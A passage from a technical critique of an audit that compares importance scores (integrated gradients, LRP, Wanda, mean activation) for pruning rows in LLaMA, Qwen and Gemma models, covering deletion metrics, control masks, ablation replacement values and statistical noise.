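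The table shows results with 30% of the rows removed. Accuracy is for the model without its lowest-ranked rows. Guessing would average about 31%, because four of the benchmarks offer four options, three offer two, and the last, LAMBADA, asks for the missing final word of a passage.

| Selector | LLaMA-3.1-8B, lowest removed | Highest removed | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B, lowest removed | Highest removed | Accuracy |
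|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 10.6 | 10.6 | 67.1% | 18.6 | 18.6 | 64.9% |
| Consensus-2 | 66 | 1.54 million | 39.2% | 187 | 28.3 million | 34.8% |
| IG | 98 | 1.40 million | 38.3% | 229 | 26.8 million | 35.5% |
| LRP | 830 | 8.32 million | 29.2% | 724 | 37.4 million | 33.2% |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 29.9% | 65,913 | 311 million | 27.9% |
| Wanda, summed | 360,083 | 976,078 | 28.5% | 19.5 million | 9.67 million | 29.2% |
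| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | 31.6% | 7.19 million | 2.09 million | 29.7% |
| Magnitude | 1.05 million | 2.03 million | 30.8% | 7.38 million | 1.66 billion | 28.8% |

Wanda and mean activation had the two most repeatable rankings but gave far worse masks than the three attribution scores. Among the attribution scores, however, LRP gave the worst mask, and its ranking was the least repeatable of all.

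The same split appears on the other three models. Removing the 30% ranked lowest by an attribution score gave perplexities between 120 and 993, while every other selector gave at least 48,000. The split also holds when the calibration text changes. When Eswar and colleagues scored the rows of LLaMA-3.1-8B on C4 and tested on WikiText-2, perplexity was 85 for Consensus-2, 206 for IG and 732 for LRP, but stayed above 260,000 for mean activation and Wanda. IG's perplexity doubled, so its good result in the table is partly due to scoring and testing on the same corpus.

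The paper describes the attribution scores as two to four orders of magnitude more accurate at finding dispensable rows. That figure is a ratio of perplexities, and perplexity grows exponentially with the loss. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the Consensus-2 mask adds 1.8 to the average loss per token and the Wanda mask adds 10.4, about six times as much, which is still a very large difference.

But even the best of these masks is unusable at the removal rate the engineer wants. Perplexity rises sixfold, and accuracy falls from 67% most of the way to the 31% she would get by guessing. On LAMBADA, where guessing would score zero, accuracy falls from 77% to 9%. At 10% removal, Consensus-2 gives a perplexity of 16.2 and an accuracy of 58%, and some retraining might repair that damage.

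A score can also do well when tested at the top of the ranking and badly at the bottom. Removing the highest-ranked 5% of LLaMA-3.1-8B gives a perplexity of about 715,000 for mean activation, close to the 653,000 for IG. Removing the lowest-ranked 5% gives 4,175 for mean activation and 13.3 for IG. Testing only the top would therefore have made the two scores look about equally good. Mean activation ranks some essential rows near the top, but it places others near the bottom, where pruning removes them.

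### How much of this is noise?

Random rankings show how far $L$ and $M$ can differ by chance, since the top and bottom of a random list are interchangeable. On LLaMA-3.1-8B at 5% removal, the random masks have an average perplexity of 5,647 in one arm and 101 in the other. One seed with a very high perplexity can dominate such an average. For example, two seeds at 100 and a third at 16,700 would average about 5,600.

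Eswar and colleagues say that random selection "varies negligibly", which these figures contradict. Still, no seed they report comes close to the attribution scores at 30%. On the smallest LLaMA model, the three bottom-deletion seeds range from about 360,000 to 707,000, while LRP gives 288. Single runs are enough to establish a difference that large, but not to choose between Consensus-2 (66) and IG (98) for another model.

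Noise is a bigger problem for two of the paper's claims about Wanda. The first is that Wanda inverts the order of importance on LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, because removing its lowest-ranked 30% of rows did more damage than removing its highest-ranked 30%. On Qwen3-8B, this happened at only one of the 18 removal rates, the 30% that the paper highlights. At 25%, perplexity was 2.05 million after removing the lowest-ranked rows and 50.1 million after removing the highest-ranked, and at 35% it was 6.74 million and 31.4 million. The random ranking also appears inverted at 30%, by a larger factor than Wanda. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, removing the lowest-ranked rows did more damage at seven of the 18 rates. The evidence that Wanda's row sums rank rows backwards is therefore weak, although there is strong evidence that they produce bad masks.

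The second claim is that more calibration data pushes Wanda's scores further from causal relevance. On LLaMA-3.1-8B at 30% removal, perplexity did rise from about 197,000 with 8 passages to 360,000 with 128. But the same increase in data lowered perplexity at 10%, 20% and 50% removal (from 263,000 to 89,000 at 50%). These are probably random differences between models that had already stopped working.

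### Why the validity gap misleads

To summarise both deletions in one number, Eswar and colleagues use the validity gap,

$$\text{Gap} = M - L,$$

where a large positive gap is supposed to mean that the selector separates important rows from dispensable ones. But $M$ is often in the millions, and then $L$ hardly affects the result. For LRP on LLaMA-3.1-8B, $M$ is 8.32 million and $L$ is 830. If LRP had chosen its bottom rows as well as Consensus-2 did, $L$ would have been 66 and the gap would have grown by about 0.01%. The engineer cares mainly about $L$, because those are the rows she would remove.

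The logarithm of the ratio avoids this. If $\ell_M$ and $\ell_L$ are the average losses per token after the two deletions, then $M=e^{\ell_M}$ and $L=e^{\ell_L}$, so

$$\log_{10}\frac{M}{L} = \frac{\ell_M-\ell_L}{\ln 10}\approx 0.43\,(\ell_M-\ell_L).$$

A log ratio of 1 means that removing the top rows gives ten times the perplexity of removing the bottom rows. Zero means that removing either end does equal damage, and a negative value means that removing the bottom rows does more damage. The log ratios below aren't in the paper but are calculated from its perplexities at 30% removal.

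| Selector | LLaMA-3.1-8B, gap | Log ratio | LLaMA-3.2-1B, lowest removed | Gap | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus-2 | 1.54 million | 4.37 | 149 | 771,526 | 3.71 |
| IG | 1.40 million | 4.16 | 603 | 820,446 | 3.13 |
| LRP | 8.32 million | 4.00 | 288 | 104 billion | 8.56 |
| Mean activation | 790,875 | 0.82 | 93,828 | 1.67 million | 1.27 |
| Wanda, summed | 615,995 | 0.43 | 359,248 | 650,003 | 0.45 |
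| Magnitude | 976,135 | 0.29 | 364,252 | 326,065 | 0.28 |
| Random | −116,854 | −0.07 | 548,318 | −203,982 | −0.20 |

On LLaMA-3.2-1B, deleting the lowest-ranked parts leaves a perplexity of 603 when IG does the ranking and 93,828 when mean activation does. Mean activation is still the better selector by the gap, which is twice as large as IG's. By the log ratio, IG is well ahead, 3.13 to 1.27.

The paper also plots the logarithm of the gap, but the gap doesn't show how large $L$ is. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the logarithms would be similar, at 5.90 for mean activation and 6.19 for Consensus-2, even though the log ratios are 0.82 and 4.37.

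One precedent for using a ratio is *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), which uses the log ratio of perplexities between consecutive masking steps to find the point where a model that handles text and images suddenly fails. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) recommends perplexity for finding critical neurons because its exponential form makes it very sensitive to local damage. That sensitivity also makes the difference between two perplexities hard to interpret. Samek and colleagues compared curves from both ends of a ranking by subtracting scores from the classifier's last linear layer, before any conversion to probabilities, so the log ratio is closer to the original method than the difference in perplexity is.

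### When a model does worse than guessing

The log ratio still gives too much weight to extreme values of $M$. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, LRP has a log ratio of 8.56 and Consensus-2 has 3.71, even though masking LRP's lowest-ranked rows does more damage (a perplexity of 288, against 149 for Consensus-2). LRP's ratio is higher only because perplexity reaches 104 billion when its highest-ranked rows are masked.

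Uniform guessing gives a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, $V$, which is about 128,000 for LLaMA-3 models. A model with a perplexity of 104 billion is therefore far worse than uniform guessing. Whether a broken model's perplexity is 1 million or 104 billion depends on how strongly it favors wrong tokens, which has little to do with how well the selector found the important rows.

Perplexity in this range can fall as the damage increases. Removing IG's top 5% from Qwen3-8B gives a perplexity of 110 billion, but removing its top 30% gives 26.8 million. The paper advises readers to treat values near the computer's numerical limit, around $10^{38}$, only as a sign that the model collapsed. For LLaMA-3, it seems reasonable to apply that advice from about 128,000 upwards, since uniform guessing would give that perplexity.

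One remedy is to cap perplexity at $V$ before taking the ratio. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, Consensus-2 then scores 3.29, IG 3.12 and LRP 2.19. Mean activation and Wanda score zero because deleting either their lowest-ranked or their highest-ranked parts leaves the model worse than guessing. The cap also removes LRP's artificial lead on LLaMA-3.2-1B, where Consensus-2 scores 2.93, LRP 2.65, IG 2.33 and mean activation 0.14.

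With the cap, every selector in these examples has the same $M$, so they differ only in $L$. An engineer who wants to prune could compare $L$ alone. Someone studying the top of the ranking would need to delete far fewer rows, because removing the 5% of rows with the highest attribution scores already breaks all five models.

She can also average the log ratio over several removal rates, much as Samek and colleagues averaged over deletion steps. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the average over the six rates from 5% to 30%, without the cap, is 4.91 for Consensus-2, 4.55 for IG, 3.93 for LRP, 1.54 for mean activation, 0.19 for Wanda and −0.59 for random choice. Mean activation seems to contain some information about importance on this model, mostly at low removal rates, while Wanda's row sums contain very little.

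### Looking inside a bad mask

A high $L$ means that a mask contains rows the model needed, but it doesn't show where they are. To locate them, Eswar and colleagues divided each selector's 30% mask on LLaMA-3.2-1B into about 30 groups and counted a group as dangerous if perplexity exceeded 33, twice the undamaged value. They don't explain how they formed the groups, but the number would fit two groups for each of the model's 16 blocks, one for the attention half and one for the MLP half.

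Wanda and mean activation each had four dangerous groups, LRP had one, and IG and Consensus-2 had none. Wanda's four groups contain 46,800 of the about 113,050 rows in its mask, or 41.4%. The corresponding share is 35.2% for mean activation and 1.0% for LRP. The paper's appendix correctly describes the 41.4% as a share of the masked neurons in one place, but mistakenly calls it a share of the dangerous neurons in another.

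These shares count every row in a dangerous group, so they don't measure how many individual rows are dangerous. A few vital rows could push a group of 10,000 over the threshold. Large groups are also more likely to cross the threshold whatever rows they contain. Wanda's dangerous groups have 11,700 rows on average, compared with about 3,500 for all the groups in its mask. Dividing random masks in the same way would show how much of the result comes from group size, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

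Groups that each pass a test separately may still be unsafe to remove together. Apparently none of the groups in IG's mask doubles perplexity by itself, but removing the whole mask raises perplexity from 16.5 to 603. Consensus-2's mask also has no dangerous groups, and removing all of it raises perplexity to 149.

Another result needs checking. The paper's lowest perplexity for a 30% mask on LLaMA-3.1-8B is 10.7, almost the same as the intact model's 10.6. This mask removes only the rows that both LRP and IG rank in their lowest 30%. According to the paper's overlap figures, these make up at least 19% of all rows and include every row in Consensus-2's 5% mask. But removing the rows in that 5% mask alone gives a perplexity of 12.6. For both results to be right, removing some 200,000 more rows would have to undo most of the damage. This is possible in a network where components interact, but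 an error in building one of the masks seems at least as likely.

### A model where the stable scores win

At low removal rates on Gemma-3-12B, Wanda and mean activation beat all three attribution scores. The table shows perplexity and average accuracy after removing the lowest-ranked rows. The intact model has a perplexity of 19.0 and an accuracy of 69.2%.

| Selector | Perplexity, 10% removed | Accuracy | Perplexity, 20% removed | Accuracy |
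|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, summed | 19.0 | 69.2% | 7.88 million | 29.2% |
| Mean activation | 19.0 | 69.2% | 39 trillion | 29.2% |
| IG | 57.1 | 65.2% | 70.8 | 58.5% |
| Consensus-2 | 46.1 | 64.5% | 81.5 | 58.8% |
| LRP | 36.3 | 58.5% | 183 | 42.8% |
| Random | 204 | 37.5% | 477,000 | 28.6% |

With 5% of the rows removed, IG is no better than chance, with a perplexity of 45.1 against 34.5 and 44.2 for the two random arms. At 10%, the masks chosen by Wanda and mean activation do no measurable harm. By 20%, the order of the methods has reversed completely. Wanda or mean activation is therefore the right choice at 10% and IG or Consensus-2 at 20%, so an engineer who tests at only one of these rates could choose the wrong method for the other.

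Eswar and colleagues take the low-rate result as confirmation that the bottom of these two rankings is correct on Gemma, but they don't say which rows are there. Their model table lists 499 linear layers in 38 blocks, although seven per block would make only 266. Gemma-3-12B also accepts images, so some of the extra layers may belong to its image encoder, which is unused when the input is text. Rows in those layers would have no activation during calibration, and both scores would rank them last. If these idle rows ran out between 10% and 15% removal, that would fit the perplexity results, which stay at exactly 19.0 up to 10% and then jump at 15% to 680 for mean activation and 15,100 for Wanda.

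This explanation is a guess, but listing the masked rows by layer would show whether it is correct. If it is, the two masks are harmless when the model processes text but would probably ruin its ability to describe a photograph.

On LLaMA-3.2-3B, as on Gemma, which method does better depends on the removal rate. At 10% removal, Consensus-2 has a perplexity of 257 and IG has 25.6, but at 25% Consensus-2 has 74.9 and IG has 587. Consensus-2 does less damage at 25% than at 10%. The paper's statement that Consensus-2 gives the lowest perplexity on four of the five models is true at 30%, but it would mislead someone who planned to remove 10% of LLaMA-3.2-3B.

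Results also depend on how much is removed in studies outside the audit. A review of image explanations, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), reports that removing pixels in the order given by integrated gradients (IG) makes a prediction collapse fastest at first, but the decline then levels off. *FN-Prune* (2026) compares a new score for experts with a count of how often the router uses them, removing the same number of experts from every layer. When half of OLMoE's experts are removed, perplexity is 32.5 with the new score and 49.1 with the count. When a quarter are removed, the new score improves on the count in only one of the three model families.

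How the scores compare also depends on the outcome measured. On LLaMA-3.1-8B at 30% removal, mean activation's mask gives 168 times the perplexity of LRP's, but both pruned models score near chance on the benchmarks. On Gemma at 10% removal, LRP has the best perplexity of the three attribution scores but the worst accuracy.

A global deletion test also does not show whether a selector chose the wrong rows or took too many from one layer. In *FN-Prune*, removing half of OLMoE's experts gives perplexities above 2,300 when all the experts are ranked in one list, but perplexities in the tens when each layer has a quota. A score that does badly in one global list might therefore do much better if the number of rows taken from each layer were fixed. A layer-matched control can separate the two effects.

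A selector is therefore valid only for a particular model, removal rate and outcome. The audit supports the claim that Consensus-2 preserves the prediction of Wikipedia text far better than Wanda's row sums do when 30% of the rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B are removed in one global ranking. An engineer who plans to remove 10% of the rows from another model has to repeat the deletions on that model, at 10% and at higher and lower rates. If the model is needed to write code, the test has to measure the code it writes.

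## Choosing controls and replacement values

The engineer needs control masks to find out whether a selector's result comes from its choice of layers or rows. Each control mask copies one property of the selector's mask and randomises the rest. She also has to choose a replacement value for removed outputs, because zero is only one of several options.

### What each control rules out

| Control mask | What it copies | What it rules out if the real mask does better |
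|---|---|---|
| Random | Total number of rows | Any removal of this size would do the same |
| Layer-matched | Number of rows in each layer | Only the number taken from each layer matters |
| Permuted ranks | One of two averaged rankings | Averaging with any second ranking would help |

Removing components at random can itself lower performance, so a drop is weak evidence of importance without a random control. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) zeroed 126 randomly chosen neurons out of more than a million in Qwen3-8B. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 94% to 64%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at 82%.

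These comparisons need masks of equal size, which casts doubt on one of the audit's claims. Eswar and colleagues report that the rows on which LRP and integrated gradients (IG) disagree carry a stronger causal signal than the rows on which they agree. Their main evidence comes from a mask of the rows that LRP ranks in its lowest 30% but IG does not. Deleting these rows from LLaMA-3.1-8B gives a perplexity of 28.0, compared with 66.1 for the 30% mask from Consensus-2, which averages the two rankings.

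The disagreement mask's apparent advantage probably comes from its smaller size. The lowest 30% of rows by LRP and the lowest 30% by IG have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.49, so they share about two-thirds of their rows. That leaves only about 10% of the model's rows in the disagreement mask, unless the researchers added others to bring it back to 30%. At 10% removal, Consensus-2 has a perplexity of 16.2 and IG 18.3, both lower than the disagreement mask's 28.0. On Qwen3-8B, the disagreement mask gives 63.1, while Consensus-2, IG and LRP all stay at or below 40 with 10% removed.

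Two sets with the same number of rows can also contain different numbers of weights. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, a row of the down projection has 14,336 weights, while a row of any other linear layer has 4,096. Matching row counts within each weight matrix removes this difference, but matching them only within each block does not.

### Averaging a ranking with noise

Consensus-2 might do well only because averaging two rankings smooths out errors. To test this, Eswar and colleagues kept the LRP ranking, shuffled the IG ranking and averaged the two. With 30% of the rows removed, perplexity was 119 on LLaMA-3.1-8B and 276 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 66 and 187 for the real Consensus-2. They conclude that averaging alone doesn't explain the advantage.

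This shows that IG's real ranks help. However, LRP alone gives 830 and 724, so averaging it with noise already removes much of the damage. Measured by loss, averaging with noise achieves 77% of the improvement from LRP to Consensus-2 on LLaMA-3.1-8B and 71% on Qwen3-8B.

The shuffled version still reflects much of LRP's ranking. About 62% of its mask comes from the 30% of rows that LRP ranks lowest, and none comes from the 22% it ranks highest. The noise may help by sparing some vital rows that LRP wrongly ranks at the very bottom, or by spreading the mask over more layers.

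The paper doesn't report the reverse test, which would keep IG's ranking and shuffle LRP's. That test would show whether LRP adds anything to IG beyond the benefit of averaging. Its result would be more useful than the reported one to someone choosing between IG and Consensus-2, because IG alone gives 98 on LLaMA-3.1-8B and beats the version with noise.

### Choosing layers and choosing rows

Eswar and colleagues also built layer-matched controls for LRP and IG. The table shows perplexity with 30% of the rows removed.

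| Model | Selector | Lowest-ranked rows | Random rows, same layers | Highest-ranked rows | Random rows, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | IG | 98 | 1,301 | 1.40 million | 481,000 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | LRP | 830 | 459 | 8.32 million | 494,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | IG | 229 | 3,239 | 26.8 million | 26.4 million |
| Qwen3-8B | LRP | 724 | 649 | 37.4 million | 35.3 million |

Neither of the two LLaMA controls copies Consensus-2's layer counts, yet the paper compares both with Consensus-2's 66 and concludes that the choice of layers alone doesn't reproduce Consensus-2's result. A fairer test would compare each control with the selector whose layer counts it copies. The paper doesn't make this comparison, although its tables contain the numbers.

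On this reading, IG passes on both models. Removing the rows it selects gives about one-thirteenth of the control's perplexity on LLaMA-3.1-8B and one-fourteenth on Qwen3-8B. LRP fails on both, because removing random rows from the same layers does no more damage than removing the rows it selects. Its large advantage over plain random masks at this removal rate therefore seems to come from how many rows it removes from each layer.

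The choice of layers matters a great deal for IG too. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity is 762,286 on average with plain random masks, 1,301 with random rows from IG's layers, and 98 with IG's own rows. Measured by the loss, about 70% of the improvement comes from the choice of layers and 30% from the choice of rows, and the split on Qwen3-8B is similar. Capping the random masks' perplexity at that of uniform guessing lowers the layers' share to about 60%.

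The evidence is too weak to conclude that LRP chooses rows worse than chance. The difference between 724 and 649 is small, and the paper gives no spread for the layer-matched controls. LRP may also choose useful rows at lower removal rates, where the paper has no such controls.

Every mask of top-ranked rows in the table leaves the model far worse than uniform guessing. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, masking LRP's top rows gives 17 times the perplexity of the control mask, but the control is also far worse than uniform guessing. The ratio therefore mainly compares two broken models, and is weak evidence that LRP identifies vital rows better than dispensable ones.

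### The missing test for Wanda and mean activation

The audit has no layer-matched control for row-summed Wanda scores, mean activation or magnitude, and it does not test ranking rows within each layer. It therefore shows only that these selectors fail in one global ranking, where rows are ranked together across all layers. *DLP* (2025) notes that Wanda normally avoids such a ranking by removing the same share of weights from every layer.

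To find out whether the global list caused the failure, the engineer could remove the lowest-scoring 30% of rows in each layer. Her plain random mask can serve as the control, since it already takes close to 30% from each layer. If the model did far better with Wanda's choice of rows removed than with the random mask, Wanda's scores would contain information about rows that the global ranking had obscured. If it did about as badly, the scores would be poor guides within layers as well.

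Some evidence on mean activation comes from the opposite end of the ranking. Ji and colleagues ranked neurons by mean absolute activation within each weight matrix, kept those near the top on four different prompts, and zeroed the highest-ranked of these. In the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, zeroing 90 such neurons raised perplexity on C4 from 11.8 to 522, while zeroing 90 random ones left it at 11.8. Zeroing random neurons drawn with regard to their modules, neurons with large weights, or much larger random sets did not reproduce the collapse either.

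So mean activation can identify some vital rows within a layer, but this experiment doesn't test whether it can identify dispensable ones.

A selector's choice of layers can also be worse than a random one. *PALS* reports that using gradients to decide how much to prune from each layer did worse than setting the amounts at random. Its own method, which uses activations to set the amounts, lowered the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B from 12.92 to 10.96 with half the weights removed, but did not help on Mistral-7B.

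### What shuffled masks showed in image classifiers

Researchers had met this problem earlier when pruning networks before training. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tested four ways to choose which weights to remove from an untrained image classifier: SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and plain magnitude. SNIP scores each weight by the absolute value of gradient times weight, which is the first-order estimate without its sign.

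These methods beat random pruning, the usual comparison. On the VGG-16 network, SNIP and SynFlow could remove 59% of the weights and still reach full accuracy after training, while random pruning could remove only 20%. Frankle and colleagues then shuffled each mask within its layers, so that every layer lost the same number of weights but in random positions. For all four methods, the shuffled masks gave accuracy after training that was as good as the original masks gave, or better. The methods had found useful proportions of weights to remove from each layer, but their choices of individual weights added nothing. None of the papers that introduced SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow had included this test.

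By contrast, shuffling the masks from magnitude pruning after training lowers accuracy. SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude also became sensitive to shuffling when Frankle and colleagues applied them after some training. They knew of no leading method for pruning trained networks that maintains its accuracy when its masks are shuffled. LRP's result on the two language models is therefore unusual, but the settings differ because the audit removes whole rows and never retrains.

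Singh and Liu (2021) offer a partial explanation in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* They found that shuffling barely changes the distribution of the weights left in each layer. Before training, a weight's position reflects nothing the network has learned, so a shuffled mask gives training much the same starting point.

*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) repeated the test on networks that learn a range of values for each weight, using masks from repeated rounds of training and magnitude pruning. It compared layer-wise shuffling with a version that removes the same proportion of weights from every layer. The layer proportions seemed to matter a great deal, but the original masks still beat the random ones. For masks based on trained weights, the layer proportions and the selection of weights within each layer can therefore both contribute,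 as they do for IG in the audit.

### Matching more than the layer

A layer-matched control can show that the choice of neurons has a large effect. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) selected 5,228 of a model's 458,752 neurons for their link to grammar. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the next predicted word 41.2% of the time on average. Disabling randomly chosen neurons, matched in number to the selected ones in each layer, changed it 3.6% of the time.

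That result rules out layer choice as the explanation, but the selected neurons may differ from random ones in other ways. For example, they may have larger outputs, and removing a large output may disrupt any later computation. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tested explanations of this kind for one attention head in Google's Gemma 4 31B. Removing the head did 2.8 times as much damage as removing controls with similar activation size or variability, but only 1.2 times as much as removing a control with output weights of similar size.

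So most of the head's apparent importance may reflect the size of its output weights. Whether that counts against a selector depends on its purpose. Output size is a good clue for an engineer who wants to avoid damage, but a researcher who claims to have found the parts that handle grammar has to show that equally large parts in the same layer don't have the same effect.

### What to put in place of a removed output

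Researchers commonly replace a component's output with one of four values: zero, its average over a set of text (mean ablation), its output on a different input (as in activation patching), or the constant that gives the lowest average loss. They have to find that constant by optimisation.

These replacements can reverse a ranking. Suppose component A outputs 10.0 on half of all inputs and 10.2 on the other half, component B outputs −1 on half and 1 on the other half, and the damage equals the square of the change in output.

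| Replacement | Damage from replacing A | Damage from replacing B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 102.02 | 1 |
| Average output | 0.01 | 1 |
| Output from a random input | 0.02 | 2 |
| Best constant | 0.01 | 1 |

Zero ablation makes A about 100 times as important as B, and mean ablation makes B 100 times as important as A. If a component's output has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected damage in this example is

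$$D_{\text{zero}}=\mu^2+\sigma^2,\qquad D_{\text{mean}}=\sigma^2,\qquad D_{\text{swap}}=2\sigma^2.$$

Zeroing A removes both a large constant that later layers depend on and the small part that varies with the input. Mean ablation removes only the variation, so it measures how much the network depends on the input-specific part of the component's output.

The best constant equals the average here only because damage is measured as the squared change. Suppose a component outputs 0 on nine inputs in ten and 10 on the tenth, and damage is the absolute change. The average output is 1, a value the component never produces. Replacing the output with 1 causes an average damage of 1.8, while replacing it with 0, the best constant, causes an average damage of 1. By definition, the best constant does the least damage on the text used for optimisation, so it gives the most cautious estimate of importance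 of any constant.

For pruning, the right replacement value is the one the finished model will contain. Eswar and colleagues set a row's weights and offset to zero, so their audit tests that kind of removal. An engineer could instead set the weights to zero and the offset to the row's average output, which stores one extra number per row and makes the pruned model match mean ablation. Rows with large, steady outputs would then be much safer to remove, and the validity of a selector that scores them highly, such as mean activation, might change.

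Ji and colleagues compared several replacements for the outputs of the 90 vital neurons in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell to 0% on all four benchmarks whether they replaced the outputs with zero, with their average over a response, or with their value at the first generated token. Mean ablation had this effect even though these neurons, like component A, have large average activations that vary relatively little. Ji and colleagues conclude that the model depends on the neurons' exact values at each token.

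The experiment shows that a realistic constant isn't enough to keep the model working, but it can't show whether the average does less damage than zero, because accuracy can't fall below 0%. On MMLU, one of the benchmarks, guessing among four options would score 25%, so the models had presumably stopped giving answers in a usable form. Measuring perplexity under each replacement would allow a finer comparison.

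Other studies choose a replacement for practical reasons. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) tried zero and mean ablation on models that score chatbot answers, and chose zero because mean ablation gave more variable results. Lower variability makes an effect easier to measure, but it doesn't make zero the right replacement for testing a given claim. *The Gradient-Causal Gap* uses mean ablation throughout and acknowledges that patching might rank the components differently. Anyone who uses such a ranking for a different intervention should recompute at least part of it.

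### Damage from unfamiliar inputs

All of these replacements can give later layers inputs unlike any in their training. The damage might come from the unfamiliar input and be weak evidence of the component's normal role. Researchers call this the distribution-shift objection.

One response is to retrain after the removal, as in two protocols that Eswar and colleagues point to, ROAR and Recursive ROAR. ROAR ("remove and retrain") deletes the parts of each input that a score marks as important, trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on such inputs, any loss of accuracy should reflect lost information. Recursive ROAR deletes in stages and recomputes the scores after each retraining, since a model may switch to other parts of the input that carry the same information.

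When the removed parts belong to the network rather than the input, retraining can teach the remaining rows to do what the deleted rows did. A word deleted from the input stays missing. As the repaired models described earlier show, even a terrible mask may look harmless after enough retraining. The test then measures whether the network can manage without those rows after further training, but it can't show whether the original network was using them.

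The objection is most serious for someone who infers from a pruned model's failure that the removed rows normally perform the damaged function. It matters less for someone deciding whether to prune those rows. If the pruned model still works, the unfamiliar inputs evidently did little harm, and the rows were safe to remove. If it fails, an engineer who won't retrain it still has a failing model, whatever the cause.

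### Why the shock need not cancel

Eswar and colleagues argue that their test avoids the problem because the validity gap is the difference between two results, so any general disruption from deletion should affect both and cancel out.

This fails even in the simplest case. Suppose the intact model has perplexity $P$, any removal of the chosen size adds $s$ to the loss, and the particular rows add $d_M$ at the top of the ranking or $d_L$ at the bottom. Then

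$$M-L = e^{s}P\left(e^{d_M}-e^{d_L}\right).$$

The shock multiplies the gap between the two perplexities, so subtraction does not cancel it. For example, suppose the baseline perplexity $P$ is 10 and that, without the shock, ablating the top rows multiplies it by 100 and ablating the bottom rows multiplies it by 2. The gap is then 1,000 − 20 = 980. If the shock multiplies both perplexities by 5, the gap becomes 5,000 − 100 = 4,900. The base-10 log ratio is 1.70 in both cases, so it removes the shock here.

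The log ratio also fails if the two masks cause different shocks, which is likely when they remove rows from different layers. *Maximum Redundancy Pruning* (2025) found that layers differ in their sensitivity to pruning across several models, criteria and tasks, and that the differences grew as more was removed. In the audit, the attribution scores are highest in early and middle layers, so their top masks remove more rows from those layers than their bottom masks do. If the shock multiplied perplexity by 50 for the top mask and by 2 for the bottom one, the log ratio would be 1.40 even for a selector that chose rows at random within each layer.

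The audit's second argument is that random masks produce a gap near or below zero. But both random masks take about the same share from every layer, so they can't reveal a shock that depends on the layer. A layer-matched control for each end of the ranking can reveal such a shock. The chosen rows may still have larger outputs than the random ones and so create more unfamiliar inputs, which is a reason to match on output size as well.

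Eswar and colleagues also point to their refusal edits, where layer-matched controls fail and the edited models keep some of their abilities. Those edits use different masks, most of them much smaller, so they can't establish that the shock cancels out in the 30% deletions.

### How many controls to run

One bad draw can dominate an average, as the audit's random masks suggested. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed six random layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B in each of five trials. One trial removed the first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370, while the other four averaged 350. The mean of all five is about 41,000, and the paper computes its ratios from such means. Reporting every value, or at least the median and range, would make the outlier visible.

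The number of controls also limits how strong the conclusion can be. If the selector's mask were no better than a random draw, it would beat all $n$ controls with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is 25% with three controls and 5% with 19.

The losses of the audit's three random seeds on LLaMA-3.2-1B have a standard deviation of about 0.35, which can be used to estimate how large a difference a given number of controls can detect. If layer-matched masks vary by a similar amount and their losses are roughly normally distributed, a mask's perplexity has to differ from the controls' typical value by a factor of about 5.6 to be significant at the usual 95% level with three controls, or about 2.1 with 20. By this standard, IG's advantage of 13 or 14 times over its controls is significant, but LRP's disadvantage of 1.8 times on LLaMA-3.1-8B is not. The estimate is crude because it comes from three models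 that had already collapsed, and masks that leave a model working may vary more or less.

For the engineer, about 20 layer-matched masks at her planned removal rate would be a reasonable minimum. She should also compute the selector's own mask from several separate calibration samples, since a single mask can't show how much its result depends on the calibration text.

Variation in the test text needs a separate interval. The engineer can measure the loss with the real mask and with a control on the same passages, take the difference for each passage, and resample whole passages repeatedly to see how much the average difference varies. *Prune to Probe* (Qi and Jiang, 2026) uses similar resampling to evaluate a method that decides when a reasoning model can stop. The method saved an average of 99.55 token computations per answer, with a 95% interval of 62 to 144. Qi and Jiang resampled by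 prompt because each prompt produced two related answers. An interval of this kind does not include variation from the choice of random masks.

Qi and Jiang's study also shows why a new use of a mask needs new controls. Briefly zeroing 256 selected values in Qwen3-8B had a larger effect on the model's tendency to stop than zeroing the same number of random values in each layer. When they used their findings to change the pruning mask permanently, the savings were no longer reliable, and the change did no better than a matched random change.

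Claims about a type of model, rather than one trained copy, also need several training runs. In *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, removing high-gradient components from small models trained to sort numbers raised accuracy on familiar lengths by 9 percentage points in one of nine runs and lowered it by 39 in another. An engineer who only wants to prune the released LLaMA-3.1-8B can ignore this variation, but her result may not hold for the next version.

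## Testing single heads and experts when parts are redundant

Models have few enough attention heads and experts that an engineer can remove each one in turn and measure how much the loss rises. For example, OLMoE has 1,024 experts, and LLaMA-3.1-8B has the same number of heads. The engineer then ranks the components by the increase in loss and correlates this ranking with the importance score. A high correlation means that the score predicts the effect of removing one component while keeping all the others. But pruning removes hundreds of components together, and in a redundant network this can have a very different effect from removing them one at a time.

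### Gradients in small transformers

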